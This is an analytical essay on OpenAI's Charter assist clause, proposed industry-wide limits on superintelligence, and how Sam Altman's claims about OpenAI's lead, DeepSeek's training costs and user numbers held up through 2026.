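The new passage is broader in one way, because it could lead OpenAI to pause while it was ahead. But it describes OpenAI going back to its own work after the pause, whereas under the Charter OpenAI would stop competing. The passage is also a prediction, so OpenAI could hardly break it.

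The clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website on June 24, 2026, so reports that treated the new principles as the end of it were premature. Altman's post doesn't mention the Charter. OpenAI could not take the page down without breaking its agreement with the California Attorney General. It might have more freedom to edit the text, since the agreement refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address and doesn't reproduce the wording.

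The omission still deserves an explanation. In the same post, Altman promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He does not say why the list leaves out a commitment that state officials had negotiated six months earlier, or which document takes precedence if the two conflict.

The campaign Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose how it would put the clause into practice, and asked again in September 2026. It wants OpenAI to state in its first annual report on its mission, which California's agreement requires, whether it is still committed to the clause and what it has done to prepare. The clause has some legal force, because the attorneys general can hold OpenAI to the agreements that name the Charter. But that force is weaker than it was before the restructuring, and OpenAI has no known plan for carrying out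 the clause.

The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that neither the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit nor that of its corporation explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. The Charter partly fills that gap.

### From yielding to shared limits

By the autumn of 2026, Altman was talking about arrangements in which every leading developer would hold back. In September, Fortune's editor asked him why he didn't meet with Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to come up with a safety plan. "I think that will happen," he replied. According to a Bloomberg report that Oreskovic cites, he had told staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, possibly together with other laboratories, though it was unclear whether all of them would agree. He did not say whether a pact would mean a halt or a slowdown, or how anyone would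 monitor it.

Altman made one concrete offer, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of access for independent evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. If both companies follow through, the published findings could help each judge the other's safety. For now the offer is only a public statement, as the clause was in 2018.

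On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They also praise commercial competition, which they say "helps prevent a concentration of power". The assist clause, by contrast, rests on the worry that competition late in AGI development could be dangerous.

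A shared limit avoids some of the clause's problems. Nobody has to identify the leader or decide whether its values are good enough, and no company has to hand its staff to another. But nearly everyone has to join. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, whereas if it observed a limit that a capable rival ignored, the rival would move ahead.

The two arrangements also disadvantage different companies. The follower gives up the race under the assist clause, while the leader would lose its advantage under an agreed limit on capability. For example, if the limit is 100 on some scale, the leader has already reached it, and a follower at 80 gains 10 a year, the two are level after two years. If the limit then rises, they restart the race as equals. That is the worst possible position in the Armstrong model, because the leader's safety level falls to zero when there is no gap between two teams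 that mind losing. A limit that rises in steps would therefore rely heavily on someone enforcing the safeguards at each step.

Altman summarised the idea in a post on X, writing that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). That leaves open whose confidence counts, and whether "human capabilities" means those of an average person, the best expert or a large organisation. A system might also be far better than people at mathematics and worse at other work, so a single limit would need some way to combine the two. If "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI's help, every improvement in AI would justify a higher limit on AI.

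Anthropic announced steps the same day that it could take without waiting for a pact. Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These concessions are small compared with giving up the race, but outsiders can check at least some of the dates.

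The assist clause would still have a purpose even under a well-designed limit on superintelligence, because OpenAI wrote it for the approach to AGI and the proposed limits concern systems well beyond human ability. Developers could agree to the limits and still race each other until they reached the first limit.

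## What Altman said about OpenAI's lead

OpenAI would have to act on the assist clause only if a rival got ahead of it. From 2023 to 2025, Altman spoke publicly several times about how likely that was. He made three separate claims, though people tend to quote them as one long boast. The first is that a small team can't afford to train a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, on which many products are built) that competes with OpenAI's. The second is that OpenAI's models are better than its rivals'. The third is that people would stay with OpenAI's products even if other companies' models were just as good.

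Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If training costs billions, small startups have no chance, but Google can afford it and might build the better model. If a startup did match OpenAI's model for $10 million, ChatGPT might keep its users anyway, because switching is a nuisance. The claim about quality is most relevant to the assist clause, because the clause's trigger depends on how close each developer is to AGI. The cost of training also matters, because it limits who the rival could be.

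### "Totally hopeless"

At a question-and-answer session during Altman's visit to India in June 2023, an Indian venture capitalist asked him whether three very clever engineers with $10 million, not $100 million, could build "something truly substantial" in AI. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) quotes his answer in full. Altman said OpenAI was going to tell them that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He said they shouldn't try, but "it's your job to try anyway", and that he believed both of those things. The audience laughed, and he added, "I think it is pretty hopeless."

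This is a claim about cost. The investor had asked about anything substantial, but Altman answered only about foundation models, so he left open whether a small team could build something good on top of another company's model. One would expect a former head of the startup investor Y Combinator to tell founders to try anyway, but Altman also said twice that they would fail.

Altman stood to gain if founders believed this, because OpenAI sold developers access to its models, and a founder who gave up on training one was a likely customer. On June 8 he told an audience in Delhi that he would love to invest in Indian startups, according to Inc42's *Looking To Invest In Indian Startups*, and OpenAI's venture fund had set aside $100 million for young companies.

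### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The remark became embarrassing for him in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. V3, released in December 2024, is a foundation model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, which saves a lot of computing. R1, released in January, is V3 with further training, in which the model works through problems by trial and error and earns a reward for correct answers. R1 did about as well as o1, then OpenAI's best-known reasoning model. Investors wondered whether anyone needed so many expensive chips, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%.

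On social media, people set Altman's "$10 million" exchange beside DeepSeek's own figure for V3. The company breaks it down in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching it to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
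| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for the run that produced the finished model. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying chips. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen made much the same point about the "hundreds of experiments" behind the final run, but he wrongly added that the figure omits post-training, which is in the table.

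Together, those experiments use a lot of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another open model, describes testing four values for a single setting in one stage of post-training, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at DeepSeek's rental price, and more than seven times what DeepSeek reports for all of V3's post-training.

The best-known estimate for DeepSeek as a company comes from Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He also writes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between about $6 million and tens of millions, not the billions that American companies spend on everything. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so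 he had reasons to understate DeepSeek's achievement and exaggerate its stock of chips. But DeepSeek also distinguishes the cost of one training run from a company's total spending, so that distinction doesn't depend on trusting him.

DeepSeek's figure doesn't by itself prove Altman wrong. The investor asked about a team of Indian engineers with $10 million for everything, and DeepSeek reportedly owned chips worth a hundred times that. At $2 per chip-hour, the engineers could have rented enough chips for V3's final run, with $4.4 million left to pay themselves and to work out what to run. V3 also came out eighteen months after Altman's remark. Amodei guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. If so, the same model would have cost eight times as much in June 2023, or about $45 million.

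Amodei uses the same trend to argue that V3's low cost was not surprising. A year of normal progress should make a model about four times cheaper to train. He thinks V3 was also weaker than the best American models, which accounts for another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been on trend. Altman made a similar argument to Bloomberg in 2025, saying he didn't think DeepSeek had "figured out something way more efficient than we figured out", as Barchart reported. The opposite conclusion might have alarmed both men's investors. The fourfold rate is Amodei's guess, but the popular comparison was unfair even if he is wrong about it.

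In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that R1's extra training had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Anyone can download V3, so a team with $10 million could start from it and pay for more than thirty training runs like R1's. That isn't training a foundation model, so it doesn't contradict what Altman said. But R1 was surely "something truly substantial", which is what the investor had asked about.

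Altman made roughly this distinction when he returned to India on February 5, 2025. Storyboard18 reported that, speaking alongside the country's IT minister, he said his remark had perhaps "been taken out of context" and belonged to "a very specific time". He still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Reasoning models weren't cheap either, he said, "but it's doable". DeepSeek's figures are consistent with this, since pre-training accounts for about 91% of the reported cost of V3 and R1 together. His complaint about context is only partly fair. He had been talking about foundation models, but he didn't limit his 2023 answer to that moment.

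Altman's tone had changed by February 2026, when he told a summit in India that the country was "well positioned to lead in AI" and mentioned that 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week. *‘India well positioned to lead and shape AI’, says Sam Altman* (Padmanabhan, 2026) presents this as a sharp turn. But in 2023 he had been asked about a small budget, and praise for a country of that size doesn't address what three engineers can afford.

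### From "much better models" to "less of a lead"

Altman's remarks about quality changed faster than his remarks about cost. On December 27, 2024, shortly after DeepSeek released V3, he posted on X that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" but extremely hard to do something new and risky. He named nobody, but *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) described the post as an apparent dig at DeepSeek. V3 had been identifying itself as ChatGPT, which suggested that its training data included ChatGPT's output.

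He had a point about R1. Amodei writes that it essentially replicated o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. V3 is a poorer example, because Amodei credits its engineers with genuine innovations in efficiency. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, which would be a cruder form of copying. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's training data included web pages with AI-written text. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that this denial was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

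Altman meant his post as praise for original research, but it also suggests that such research offers a company little protection. If rivals can easily copy whatever works, a discovery gives OpenAI a lead of only a few months.

He didn't concede this in his first public response to R1, on Monday, January 27. He called it "an impressive model", particularly for the price, and welcomed the competition, but added that "we will obviously deliver much better models" (The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*). He posted this on the day technology shares fell, when OpenAI's backers most needed to hear that their money was buying something DeepSeek couldn't match. OpenAI needed much more of that money, and within months it had raised $40 billion in a round with SoftBank, according to Windows Central.

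Altman was more candid on Friday, when a user in a Reddit question-and-answer session asked how DeepSeek changed his plans for future models. He replied, "We will produce better models, but we will maintain less of a lead ..." (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025)). He repeated Monday's promise of better models but dropped the word "much". His admission that the lead would shrink is the most believable thing he said about competition in this period, because it didn't help OpenAI with investors or customers. He didn't say how large the lead had been or how much it would shrink, so any reduction would have proved him right.

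### A billion users or the best model

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (March 2025), the business analyst Ben Thompson asked Altman which would be worth more in five years, a site with a billion daily users that didn't have to pay to attract them or the most advanced model. Altman answered, "The 1-billion user site I think." He compared AGI to the transistor, which became cheap and spread into everything, and said that AGI "on its own will not be a differentiator". He said most models would soon become commodities, except those at "the very, very leading edge".

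Altman listed three advantages a company could have: a giant internet business with several popular services, the cheapest way of running models (from chips to energy), and the best research and models. But the advantage he talked about most was the user base. He wanted people to have a personal AI that had learned about them over the years, and to use it on other companies' sites by signing in with an OpenAI account. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), he describes a similar service that remembers the context of a person's entire life. A rival with an equally good model would then start out knowing nothing about the customer. How much that protects OpenAI depends on whether people come to rely on this memory and whether they can take it with them when they leave.

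Thompson argued that the people who pay for ChatGPT are those who look for useful tools, and that they will try all the other models too. Casual users are more likely to stay, but they don't pay, so he thought OpenAI should sell advertising. Altman preferred subscriptions and said, "I kind of just don't like ads that much." Thompson had the stronger argument. As long as OpenAI earned its money from the customers most likely to notice a better model, it needed good models to keep them, so the claim about users depended partly on the claim about quality.

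Altman's own account of DeepSeek's success gives another reason for doubt. He told Thompson that the model went viral not because of its capability, but because DeepSeek offered a frontier model for free and let people watch it reason, while OpenAI hid its models' reasoning. If he is right, a newcomer drew a huge audience within days without having a better model. That is a concern for OpenAI, which expects its audience to be its main defence.

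The timing of the interview also suited OpenAI. Two months after DeepSeek had made good models look easy to match, Altman told an audience interested in business strategy that the real value lay in what OpenAI had more of than anyone else. That doesn't make him wrong, but his view fits poorly with the Charter, because if AGI is going to be as common as the transistor, it matters much less who builds it first and there is less reason to fear a race for it.

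### The turn to open weights

OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. When a Reddit user asked about this in the January session, Altman said that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority. Willison (2025) quotes the full answer. This was an easy thing to say on a forum full of people who like downloading models, and Altman did not promise to release any.

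In the March interview, Thompson noted that OpenAI had warned the US government about businesses building on DeepSeek's "freely available" models, and asked whether the solution was to make its own models freely available. "Yeah, I think we should do that," Altman said. OpenAI followed through on August 5, releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model performed close to o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models, on core tests.

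Later that month Altman told CNBC that without such a release the world was going to be "mostly built on Chinese open source models", and that this "loomed large" among the reasons for the decision (Newsio (2025)). Other reasons, Fortune (2025) had reported in April, were that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models and that OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its competitors caught up. The argument about China suited the company's dealings with governments, to which OpenAI was offering the new models as a way to build AI "on US-led rails".

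Releasing these models was consistent with what Altman had told Thompson. If most models are about to become commodities, a company loses little by giving one away, and it gains some developers who might otherwise have learned to build on DeepSeek. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI kept its best models to itself. So OpenAI did change its practice, but not for the models its lead depended on.

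### The standings in November 2026

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead represents roughly four months of progress. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable.

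Altman was therefore right that OpenAI's lead would shrink, but he was too optimistic in expecting to keep one, since by then the company had no clear lead. OpenAI did keep producing better models than DeepSeek, the rival he had been asked about, as he had promised. The best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they remain some months behind the leading American models. In January 2025 Amodei described DeepSeek's V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older, so Chinese developers have kept pace with rapid progress at the frontier but have not caught up.

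Copying may be part of the reason. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using the outputs of American models on an "industrial" scale to train their own. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). To the extent that the official is right, these companies can follow American developers closely but will struggle to overtake them, because they need more advanced models to learn from.

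The claim about cost has also held at the frontier. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are all far larger than a team of three engineers with $10 million. The claim has held up poorly below the frontier, because a small team can now start with a strong model that someone else paid to train.

Altman has been right about users so far. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all, up from just over 800 million for ChatGPT a year earlier, and it gained them while its advantage in model quality was disappearing. But Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million the year before, and many people presumably use both. Neither company has announced the billion daily users that Thompson asked about.

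Making money from those users is harder. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* reported in 2026 that DeepSeek charged developers $0.28 per million input tokens, about a sixth of OpenAI's $1.75, and that the Chinese company Zhipu sold subscriptions for around $3 a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. Altman had told Thompson that he didn't much like ads, but by then he was trying to work out which kind would suit ChatGPT best.
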